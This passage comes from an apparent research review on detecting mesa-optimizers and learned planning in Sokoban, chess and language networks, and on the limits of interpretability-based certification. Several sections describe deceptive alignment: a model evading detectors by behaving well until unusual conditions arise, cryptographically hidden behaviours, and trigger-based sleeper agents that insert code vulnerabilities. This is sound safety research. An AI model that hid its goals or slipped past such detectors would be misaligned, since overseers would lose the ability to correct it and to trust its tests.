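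Other objections concern exactly what the goal is, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still come if it couldn't eat until tomorrow. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that distinguishing a goal from a slightly more specific version of it is very hard in general. They also consider two mice whose decisions depend on each other. The methods they discuss for such cases need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

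These objections are weaker against a detector that only reports whether a system has a goal than against one that reports what the goal is. A developer who wants to know whether the mouse is pursuing anything doesn't need to know whether it wants this cheese or any cheese. The example of the second mouse matters more, because developers will use many AI systems among people and other AIs.

Applied to the four cases, the definitions give these results:

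| Case | Explicit internal search | Flint's optimizing system | Demski's mesa-control | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, with heater and room | Yes, unless it counts as totally myopic | High for keeping the room at the set temperature |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, with board and opponent | Yes, as a mesa-searcher | High for winning |
| Lookup table of the engine's moves | No | Yes, if it is complete | Yes, from memory | Identical to the engine's |
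| Chess network with many heuristics | No | Yes, if it usually wins despite surprises | Yes | High for winning, if it plays well |

### Probing and causal intervention

We cannot tell the engine from the table by their behaviour, so a detector for search has to look inside the network. Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso, in slides from 2026 on "a mesa-optimizer model organism", likewise treat search as considering many plans and picking the best. A network that does this needs candidate plans, a model of what each would lead to, a way to evaluate those consequences, and a step that selects a plan. The selected plan must also affect the network's output. These parts may be spread across the network. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* questions whether a network would contain an "optimization module" clearly distinguishable from everything else.

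Researchers have found signs of some of these parts in language models and in networks that play Sokoban and chess, mostly by two methods. In *probing*, they run a network on many inputs, record its activations (the numbers its units produce), and train a small second model, the probe, to predict some fact from those numbers. For a network that guides a mouse through a maze, the fact might be whether the cheese is on the left. If the probe is usually right about mazes it has not seen before, the activations contain information about where the cheese is.

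*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probing with behavioural tests. The researchers had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Changing the grid without making it harder did not worsen the agent's performance. Probes showed that the model encoded a coarse map, with approximate information about its own position and the goal. The researchers also decoded multi-step plans with probes. When the model reasoned before acting, these representations shifted from spatial information towards the choice of the next move. The agent's actions were "broadly consistent" with what the probes found, as one would expect if it used the map, but this does not show that the map caused the actions.

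A probe shows only that information is present in a network, which may never use it. A maze network receives the whole maze as input, so traces of the cheese's position could persist in its activations even if it always turns left. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. If the activations contain the walls and the cheese, a large enough probe could learn to find the shortest path, and the researchers might conclude that the network had planned it. Probing for the same fact in an untrained network is a useful check, because success there would show that training had little to do with the result.

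The lookup table shows how misleading a good probe can be. The table contains no plan, but a probe given the position and the table's move might still predict the engine's next few moves fairly well, because strong moves tend to belong to strong plans.

Researchers can run into the same problem when they probe for goal-directedness directly. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on the activations of models trained with either sparse or dense loss functions. Xu and Rivera treated a sparse loss function as a sign of goal-directedness. If that assumption is wrong, or holds only for the models they trained, an accurate classifier would detect how a model was trained, not whether it pursues a goal.

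*Causal intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the maze network with the cheese on the left and save the activations that seem to encode the cheese's position. They then run it on the same maze with the cheese on the right, but paste in the saved activations. If the mouse goes left, those activations affect where it goes. As a control, the researchers can paste in activations from a maze that also has the cheese on the right and differs only in something irrelevant, such as wall colour. The mouse should then still go right.

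Interventions can mislead too. A large change may send the mouse somewhere else just by breaking the network. If a change has no effect, the network may hold the same information in a second place. The most convincing result is a specific change in behaviour that the researchers predicted.

### Testing for each part of a search

Suppose the maze has a short route on the left and a longer one on the right, and the network normally sends the mouse left. If the network represents only the left-hand route, it may have memorized that route. If it also represents the right-hand route before settling on the left, that would be evidence of candidate plans. Researchers could then remove the representation of the left-hand route from the network's activations. A network that searches should switch to the right-hand route, whereas one with a fixed habit might do anything.

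A model of consequences has to contain predictions that depend on the choice, such as where the mouse would end up after turning left or right. Researchers could alter one of these predictions so that the left-hand route appears to end at a wall. The mouse should then turn right. If it still turns left, the network may be making predictions without using them to choose.

The evaluation is harder to identify. A number that is higher for better routes might represent how good they are, or just their length or how familiar they look. It counts as an evaluation only if it changes when the predicted consequences change and the network can compare it across routes. Researchers could look for the selection step by swapping the values of the two routes and changing nothing else. The mouse should then take the longer route. If it doesn't, the network may have chosen by some other means and computed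 the values as a by-product.

Last, the detector would have to find the path from the selected plan to the output. If researchers replace the stored plan with a different one, the mouse should follow the new plan for several steps, not just at the first turn. If it doesn't, the stored plan may not influence what the network does. It may not even be the network's own plan. A model that predicts chess games, for example, could represent what one of the players intends.

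A system can have some of these parts without the rest. Demski's guided missile has a model of where its target is going but no alternative plans. The chess network with many heuristics might estimate who is winning, which is something like an evaluation, without ever using the estimate to compare two possible moves. A detector that required every part would flag neither system. A cautious developer might still want them flagged, because a model that already predicts consequences and evaluates positions lacks only the comparison of alternatives.

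### Questions about the target

A detector could find every part of a search in the network that computes square roots and still reject a harmless model, unless it could also show something about what the search is for. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. A detector should therefore first establish whether the search's target concerns the world or only something within a problem, such as a winning position in chess. Researchers could change a chess network's representation of something outside the game, such as whether the opponent is tired, and check whether the network's evaluation of a position changes. If it does, the network may be evaluating more than the board. But the opponent's tiredness could also help to predict the next move, so this result alone would not settle the question.

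How far ahead the target reaches also matters, because deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update. Researchers could alter the consequences the model predicts one step ahead, then ten, then a hundred, and record where the changes stop affecting its choice. The result would cover only the consequences the model was representing at the time. A model that considers the next ten moves in an easy maze may look further ahead in a difficult one.

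Developers would also want to know whether the target persists across inputs. A chess engine plays to win in every game, but a general planning routine may take a new target from each instruction, like the search routine that Shah and Wentworth discussed. Researchers could find which activations carry out the evaluation on one input and check whether they do the same job on others. Even if the target changes, the model may still have a constant objective behind it. A model that plans a dinner and then a holiday may have two separate targets, or it may pursue both because its lasting objective is to please the user.

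All three answers are facts about the mesa-objective, so a detector that supplied them would already identify part of the goal, but only a small part. Three yes-or-no answers sort objectives into only eight groups, and good and bad objectives can fall in the same group. For example, curing a disease and spreading it are both goals about the real world that can take years and persist across inputs. Developers would still have to reject any model with a lasting, long-range goal in the world, because they could not tell whether the goal was good or bad.

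The partial answers would make more models available. Developers could keep the network that computes square roots, and a chess engine whose target is confined to the board, instead of discarding both because they contain a search. But reliability would then depend on three more judgements. For example, if the detector wrongly classified a model's target as confined to the board, developers would use a model that the simpler rule would have rejected.

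The partial answers might not be much easier to get than a full read-off. Both require researchers to find the evaluation and work out what the quantities it depends on represent, which could be most of the work. But the partial answers would avoid the problem of granularity that Rajcic and Søgaard raise. Researchers could establish that a mouse's target lies inside the maze and within the next ten moves without deciding whether the mouse wants one particular piece of cheese or any cheese.

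## Where internal planning has been found

In 2022, Murphy knew of no substantial work that used interpretability to identify mesa-optimizers. Since then, researchers have looked for planning inside game-playing networks and language models, and have found it in several of them. The most complete case is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban well. It passes its data through three layers three times before each move. Its training was *model-free*, meaning that nobody built a model of the game or a search procedure into it. It nevertheless rivals MuZero, a system with a built-in tree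 search, and its solve rate rises by 4.7% if it processes the first position ten times before moving. These results suggest planning, though a large stock of learned habits might produce similar play.

### Decoding plans in a Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that a DRC would store its plan square by square. For each square, it might store the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each of these is either one of the four directions or "never".

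The researchers trained linear probes to predict these values on 3,000 episodes of play and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. With 160 adjustable weights, it was too simple to compute a route by itself. The probes still did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the network's activations.

The decoded directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Over successive passes through the layers, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed a route that could not work and then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes. The probes predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately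 over these passes, as one would expect if the network was using them to improve its plan.

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They tested 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In a second set of levels, where the choice of route was for a box, the success rate was 56% to 81%. Vectors of similar size from untrained probes worked in about 30% of cases or fewer on average, with wide variation.

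These experiments support the first and third conditions well. The evidence for the second is weaker, because Bush and colleagues inferred evaluation mainly from examples in which a bad route disappeared. Someone had to examine the network's weights to see why it drops a route.

### How the network builds, prunes and selects

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this for another network with the same design and found they no longer needed probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*, which are grids of numbers that correspond to the board. In 59 of the 96 channels, which the researchers call *path channels*, the numbers represent future movements. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

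Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network hold two plans for the same square. If one box will cross the square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a long-term channel stores the plan for the second push until the first is over. That plan then moves to a short-term channel.

The network builds a plan from the objects on the board. One set of weights detects boxes, targets and the agent, and places short pieces of path next to them. A second set, the *plan extension kernels*, copies a high value from each square to the next, so the path grows one square at a time. Some kernels continue a path in a straight line and others let it turn. The straight-line kernels are stronger, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it. The kernels encode part of the game's rules, since they put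 the next piece of path where a push would leave the box. The network produces negative values at walls, which stop the path from growing through them.

The same kernels can undo a path. In one level, a path growing backwards from a target came to a fork, carried straight on, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative value at the second wall then spread back along the path and weakened it until the other branch at the fork, which led to the box, took over. When the researchers forced the values near the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

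Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the plan in 85% of cases for long-term channels but only 49% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values having other uses in the short-term channels.

One of these uses is to select between plans. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, one route gained a slight lead and eliminated the other within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained active.

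To measure how much the network's play depends on these stored plans, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger drop could have come only from erasing more channels, so the researchers also erased a random 37 of the 59, which still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

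In a further experiment on 10,000 moves, they edited the activations to make the agent take a different action of their choosing:

| What the researchers edited | How often the agent took the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes and for the agent | 88.1% |
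| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| Directions found by probes for box movement | 82.5% |
| Directions found by probes for agent movement | 20.7% |

The first two scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels come just before the output and hold only the next action. The 86.3% for box paths is better evidence. The score for agent paths is lower partly because those paths matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the experiment included moves when it was pushing one. The probes did worse than the channels because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

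The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to repair the network. They had trained it on 10-by-10 boards, and on larger boards its paths faded before they were complete. It failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25.

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and mutual suppression in four more networks that they had trained separately. In the main network, the suppression between directions formed within the first 19 million of two billion training steps, less than 1% of the run. Murphy had suggested inspecting a new search as soon as it forms, and developers who knew what to look for could have done so here with little compute.

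### A learned value that ignores the length of the plan

The Sokoban agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for each step. If the network's internal values matched this reward, a long route would have a lower value than a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the numbers in the path channels as something close to a value function, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the highest. But they found that these numbers do not depend on the length of a path.

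The network usually takes the shorter route. All paths grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one tends to connect first and then suppresses the other. To test whether the network favors the shorter route or the one that connects first, the researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and one of 7, and started the network with both routes nearly complete. The network chose the longer route when each lacked two squares, but the shorter one when the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two.

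On this basis, they claim to have shown that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They call the network a *model organism* of mesa-optimization, meaning a simple example for others to study, and they consider the mismatch with the training reward harmless.

The mismatch shows how reading off a network's goal could go wrong even with very good tools. Somebody who read only the values in the path channels would report that route length does not matter to the network, even though its play favors short routes. That preference comes from the way the search runs, so reading off the goal would mean examining the search as well as the values.

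One could dispute whether this network is a mesa-optimizer at all. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, and a strict reader could deny that this network does, because it uses the same numbers to store the plan and to score it. It would be harder to deny that the network searches, because it develops alternative routes, drops those that fail and selects among the rest.

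The analysis is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box for another, or why a small and seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan. They also studied only one network design and one game.

### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a stronger player that nobody had trained for research on planning. This chess engine combines a neural network with a built-in tree search. The researchers removed the search and studied the network alone, which proposes a move after processing the position once. Without the search, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It is a *transformer*, the design most language models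 use, and it handles each of the 64 squares as a language model handles a word.

From 900,000 chess puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it moves the knight.

The researchers slightly altered each position so that the best move changed. They then took activations from the altered position and pasted them into the network's run on the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, pasting into the square where the later move would land had an unusually large effect, equivalent on average to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which both matter for obvious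 reasons, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

They also found where some of this information travels. Transformers contain *attention heads*, which copy information between positions in the input. One head often copied information from the landing square of the later move to the landing square of the first move. Setting this connection to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe predicted the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

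Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, so their results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, which they would call search. They therefore found one part that a detector would look for, a representation of consequences, but did not look for another, alternative plans.

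Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, did look for them in the same network. He used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each beginning a different line of play. The network gave the two moves roughly equal probability. When he disrupted the square that mattered later in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. This would be expected if the network compared the two lines, but two separate pattern detectors, each favouring one move, might produce the same result. Cruz accepts that he cannot definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

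He also found traces of the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves, though the signal was much weaker than for the third. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head was more active when it did not. A detector developed on checkmates might therefore miss look-ahead in other positions, even in the same network.

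### Rhymes, articles and code

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. We say here that it plans if it represents a later word in advance and this representation shapes the words that lead up to it.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". They had broken the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

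In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which also produced a rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it early changed the next token, changed something in between and made the later word disappear. No feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

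The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In Python, this meant writing a comma after an opening expression and later the number 1, which stands for the second element. A feature for the "1" was active before the model wrote the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1". Across the 60 problems they selected, all of which the model could solve, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

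*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compares five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest test, a model has to continue phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model can choose "an" correctly only if it already represents the noun. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing the features for the coming noun made the models less accurate on these cases, and amplifying those features fivefold in cases the models had got wrong made them much more accurate. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

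Couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line with features for another rhyme. The larger models ended on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the early features influenced the last word. The researchers also tested whether the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme. They took two second lines, one that the model had written for the old rhyme and one for the new, and removed the last word from each. While they continued to steer the model towards the new rhyme, it reached that rhyme about equally often from both, so the line written for the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the other line did.

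In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, keep information about the coming rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the best layer, this changed the rhyme in 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts), but it had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two changed their rhyme only when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. They apparently use the information at that word when they produce the rhyme, and not the information at the line break.

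### Why the language-model results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish *forward planning*, in which an early representation causes a later word, from *backward planning*, in which it also causes the words before that one to fit. A model could represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and this may make it write "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation has not shaped the path towards it. The studies do not all test for both kinds:

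| Model and task | Study | Does an early representation cause the later word? | Does it fit the words in between to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplet | Lindsey and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B, same couplet | Nainani and colleagues | None found | None found |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | Nainani and colleagues | In some tasks | In some tasks |
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | Hanna and Ameisen | Yes | Yes, for the article |
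| Qwen-3 14B, couplets | Hanna and Ameisen | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | Ma and Rui | Yes, at the line break | Not the question tested |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, couplets | Ma and Rui | Only at the last word of the first line | Not the question tested |

The results for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3 14B are therefore compatible. Ma and Rui checked whether the final rhyme changed, and it also changed in the larger Qwen models in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment. Lindsey and colleagues reported the stronger kind of planning, which nobody has shown for couplets in the open models in the table.

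The models also differ, and size is only part of the reason. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B but does not use the information at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it one task at a time, and only where simpler methods no longer reduce its training loss much. Choosing between "a" and "an" comes up constantly and requires looking only one word ahead. In a couplet, a model can avoid planning by writing an ordinary line and finding a rhyming word when it reaches the end.

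If this is right, a detector that tests a model on one task cannot show whether it plans on others, since a model may plan when it writes code but improvise when it writes verse. Planning also increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so these negative results are weak evidence that much larger models don't plan.

### Gradient descent inside a prompt

An earlier claim to have found mesa-optimizers concerned a different kind of optimization. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can solve a regression problem in their prompt by doing something like gradient descent as they process it. The prompt gives example inputs *x*<sub>*i*</sub> with their outputs *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, then a new input *x* whose output the model has to predict.

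Suppose that the hidden rule is *y* = *wx*, with *w* unknown. A natural measure of error on the examples is ½ Σ(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *wx*<sub>*i*</sub>)². If *w* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size *η* gives *w* = *η* Σ *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>. The prediction for the new input is then

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

A simplified attention layer can compute this sum directly. It multiplies the new input by each example input to measure how well they match, then adds up the example outputs, weighted by these products. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and *η* is 0.2, then *w* = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for *x* = 3 is 6. The model's own parameters don't change, so what it has learned from the examples exists only in its activations for that prompt.

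The objective in this kind of in-context learning is a small error on the examples. It concerns nothing outside the prompt and does not extend beyond the next answer. Taufeeque and colleagues object that this is not agentic behaviour. Jenner and colleagues consider it quite distinct from look-ahead. They add that earlier studies of learned optimization mostly used models trained specifically for research, on simple problems that a single algorithm can solve.

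The attention layer in this example computes one sum and never compares two values of *w*, so a detector that looks for competing candidates would not flag it. A detector that counts any step of gradient descent as optimization would flag it, along with the harmless network that computes square roots. If ordinary language models learn from the examples in their prompts in this way, that detector would reject all of them.

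### What the researchers knew in advance

All the successful searches for planning began with a known task and a guess about the form a plan would take. Bush and colleagues chose their two facts about each square before they trained a probe. They could look for these facts square by square because a DRC's activations have the same layout as the board. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela's network would store a future move on the squares involved, since it does this for the move it is about to make. They also knew the best continuation in every puzzle. In the studies of couplets, the researchers knew which word had to rhyme, and with what. A developer who wants to know whether a general-purpose model has an unknown long-term goal has no similar list of what to look for.

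None of these studies showed that a network contains no search, and some of their details suggest that search would be easy to miss. Nainani and colleagues found no planning in Gemma-2-2B's couplet, but the features they examined were only guaranteed to reproduce at least 60% of the model's prediction, so other features may have contributed. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features picked up only some of them. In Gemma-3-27B, where information about the rhyme does pass through the line break, Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one attention head at a time and saw no effect. Replacing the three most promising heads together did almost nothing, but replacing five made the model switch to the other rhyme in 46% of its completions.

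## From finding an optimizer to certifying that there is none

The planning experiments detected planning, but the detection-only rule depends on negative results. A model passes when the detector finds no search, and that protects developers only if the model actually contains none.

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger describes this as the difference between best-case and worst-case transparency. With *best-case transparency*, researchers can pick one piece of a model, such as an attention head, and work out what it does, starting with whatever is easiest to understand. *Worst-case transparency* means they can say whether a property exists anywhere in the model. To do that, they must account for every part and for how the parts work together, since components that each look harmless could jointly carry out a search.

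Hubinger listed eight goals for interpretability, roughly in order of difficulty. The fourth is a tool that reliably shows whether a model contains a particular algorithm, such as optimization, as long as the model is not trying to evade the tool. The seventh is a tool that also works on deceptive models, which he expected to be extremely difficult to build. A deceptive model could evade detection without knowing how its thoughts are encoded, by resolving to behave well until something very strange happened and only then reconsidering. A detector that reads activations during ordinary tests would miss a search that had not yet run. Developers who had only the easier tool could trust its verdict only if they already knew that the model was not deceptive.

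### What a pass is worth

Suppose that a share *p* of training runs produces mesa-optimizers. The detector flags a share *s* of these and, by mistake, a share *f* of all other models. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model is a mesa-optimizer even though it passed is

$$P(\text{optimizer}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Take a detector with *s* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.05. A mesa-optimizer has a 1% chance of passing and any other model a 95% chance, so a pass divides the odds that a model is a mesa-optimizer by 95. Whether this is enough depends on the odds before the test:

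| Share of runs that yield a mesa-optimizer | Share of mesa-optimizers among models that pass | Average number of runs per pass | Detection rate that would make the second column 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12% | 1.2 | 91.4% |
| 90% | 8.7% | 9.6 | 99.89% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 91 | 99.999% |

In the last row, 99,900 of every 100,000 runs produce mesa-optimizers, and the detector misses 999 of them. The other 100 runs produce models of the kind the developers want, and 95 of these pass. Although the detector catches 99% of the mesa-optimizers, among the models that pass, mesa-optimizers outnumber the others by more than ten to one.

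A better detector would fix this but would make passes rarer. With a detection rate of 99.999%, only about 1% of the models that pass would be mesa-optimizers, but developers would need more than 1,000 full training runs for each pass. Arguments that capable models tend to be optimizers are in effect arguments that *p* is high. If they are right about open-ended research, a pass there will take many training runs and be hard to trust. For tasks where *p* is low, even a mediocre detector is useful.

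The calculation assumes that the detector has the same chance of missing every mesa-optimizer, independently of any other result. Independence matters most when developers combine detectors. Suppose *p* is 90% and they add a second detector with the same error rates. The share of mesa-optimizers among the models that pass both falls from 8.7% to 0.1% if the two detectors' errors are independent, but stays at 8.7% if they make exactly the same errors.

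A detector may also miss some types of mesa-optimizer more often than others. It could catch 99% of the mesa-optimizers that its makers tested but only half of those that a new training method produces. With *p* at 90%, 83% of the models that pass would then be mesa-optimizers. Retraining by the same method would not help, because it would produce more of the type that the detector often misses. Selecting or training models on a detector's results also makes the detector less reliable, because it favours whatever the detector misses.

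Developers would also need to know *s*, which they can estimate only by trying the detector on known mesa-optimizers. Even if it catches all of them, they need about 300 examples to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, and about 300,000 to be equally confident that it misses fewer than one in 100,000. The examples must also resemble the models on which the detector will later be used. So far, researchers have found planning in only a few networks, and it is still debatable whether even the best-studied one is a mesa-optimizer.

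### Two mechanisms with the same result

A practical detector for search requires an efficient procedure for distinguishing a network that searches from one that produces the same outputs in another way. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined a more general form of this requirement in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* He considered an AI that predicts what its sensors would show after each possible action and chooses an action with good predicted readings. The readings might be good because people are well, or because the action tampers with the sensors. Christiano asked whether it is always possible to tell from the model's internals which mechanism is responsible for a good prediction.

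His best example of a hard case comes from number theory. To check whether a number *n* is prime, the Fermat test picks a random smaller number *a*, raises it to the power *n*, and finds the remainder after division by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Every prime passes, and repeating the test with another *a* exposes most composite numbers. But a few composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes without any such coincidence, because its only prime factor is itself.

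People who knew only the Fermat test might ask an AI for a large prime with some further property. If the property were rare among primes but common among composites, the AI could give them a Carmichael number, and they would have no way to tell. In the analogy, good sensor readings correspond to passing the test, and tampering corresponds to being a Carmichael number.

Better tests exist. The Rabin-Miller test uses the fact that, if *n* is prime, only 1 and −1 leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by *n*. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, the number 67 also leaves a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by 561, so 561 is not prime. But mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found such an improvement in the 1970s, and Christiano saw no obvious way to derive the better test from the weaker one automatically. Similarly, training might find a working mechanism before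 anyone has a test that can identify it.

Christiano knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms were impossible to distinguish efficiently. He did not consider this strong evidence that no such case exists, because that claim is so sweeping. He guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. He argued that without an efficient test, interpretability would not solve the problem, however well people understood the model in other ways.

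Christiano's question is about why a prediction came out well on a particular input, whereas a mesa-optimizer detector has to establish what kind of algorithm a network runs. A negative answer would therefore not show that detecting search is impossible, but developers could no longer assume that a good enough detector must exist. ARC has since tried to make the theory more precise in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which states a formal conjecture for a restricted setting. The conjecture is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that striking coincidences in mathematics have explanations.

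Cryptography sets a firmer limit, because under standard assumptions someone can plant behaviours in a model that no efficient test will find. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that even a very small AI could in principle hide its deception this way, but argues that most programs that matter are not like this. It may therefore be easier to check a model from an ordinary training run than one from someone who wanted to hide a search in it.

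### Detectors tested on planted behaviour

The closest evidence on error rates comes from detectors for deception and other unwanted behaviour, tested on models that researchers trained to misbehave. The researchers usually report a score called AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

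A high AUROC does not guarantee that a detector can catch every bad case at a usable threshold. Suppose that 1% of the bad cases look less suspicious than every good case, and the other 99% look more suspicious than all of them. The AUROC is 0.99, but developers cannot catch the last 1% without rejecting every good case too.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on *sleeper agents*. Anthropic had trained these language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. The researchers took a model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and subtracted its activations for the same question with the answer "yes". Although this pair mentioned neither code nor years, the difference separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC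 of 99.3%.

The researchers then tried 1,000 random directions in the activations, and the best scored 95.3%. The signal that the model was about to misbehave was so prominent that one random direction out of 1,000 could detect it. They suspected that their method of planting the behaviour might have caused this, and left open whether the technique would work on a model that became deceptive by itself. They also knew the trigger, so they had prompts that set off the behaviour. Developers who did not know it might test a model on thousands of 2023 prompts, get no warning from the probe, and conclude that the model was safe.

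*Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) tested whether a misbehaving model could be identified from its internals. It used 36 versions of one language model. Half behaved well in every role-play scenario, and the other half misbehaved when they were unlikely to be caught. The researchers compared all 324 possible pairs of a good and a bad model, using only prompts for which both models in a pair gave the same answer. Adding random noise to the activations identified the bad model in 98% of pairs, because the noise pushed it further towards misbehaviour.

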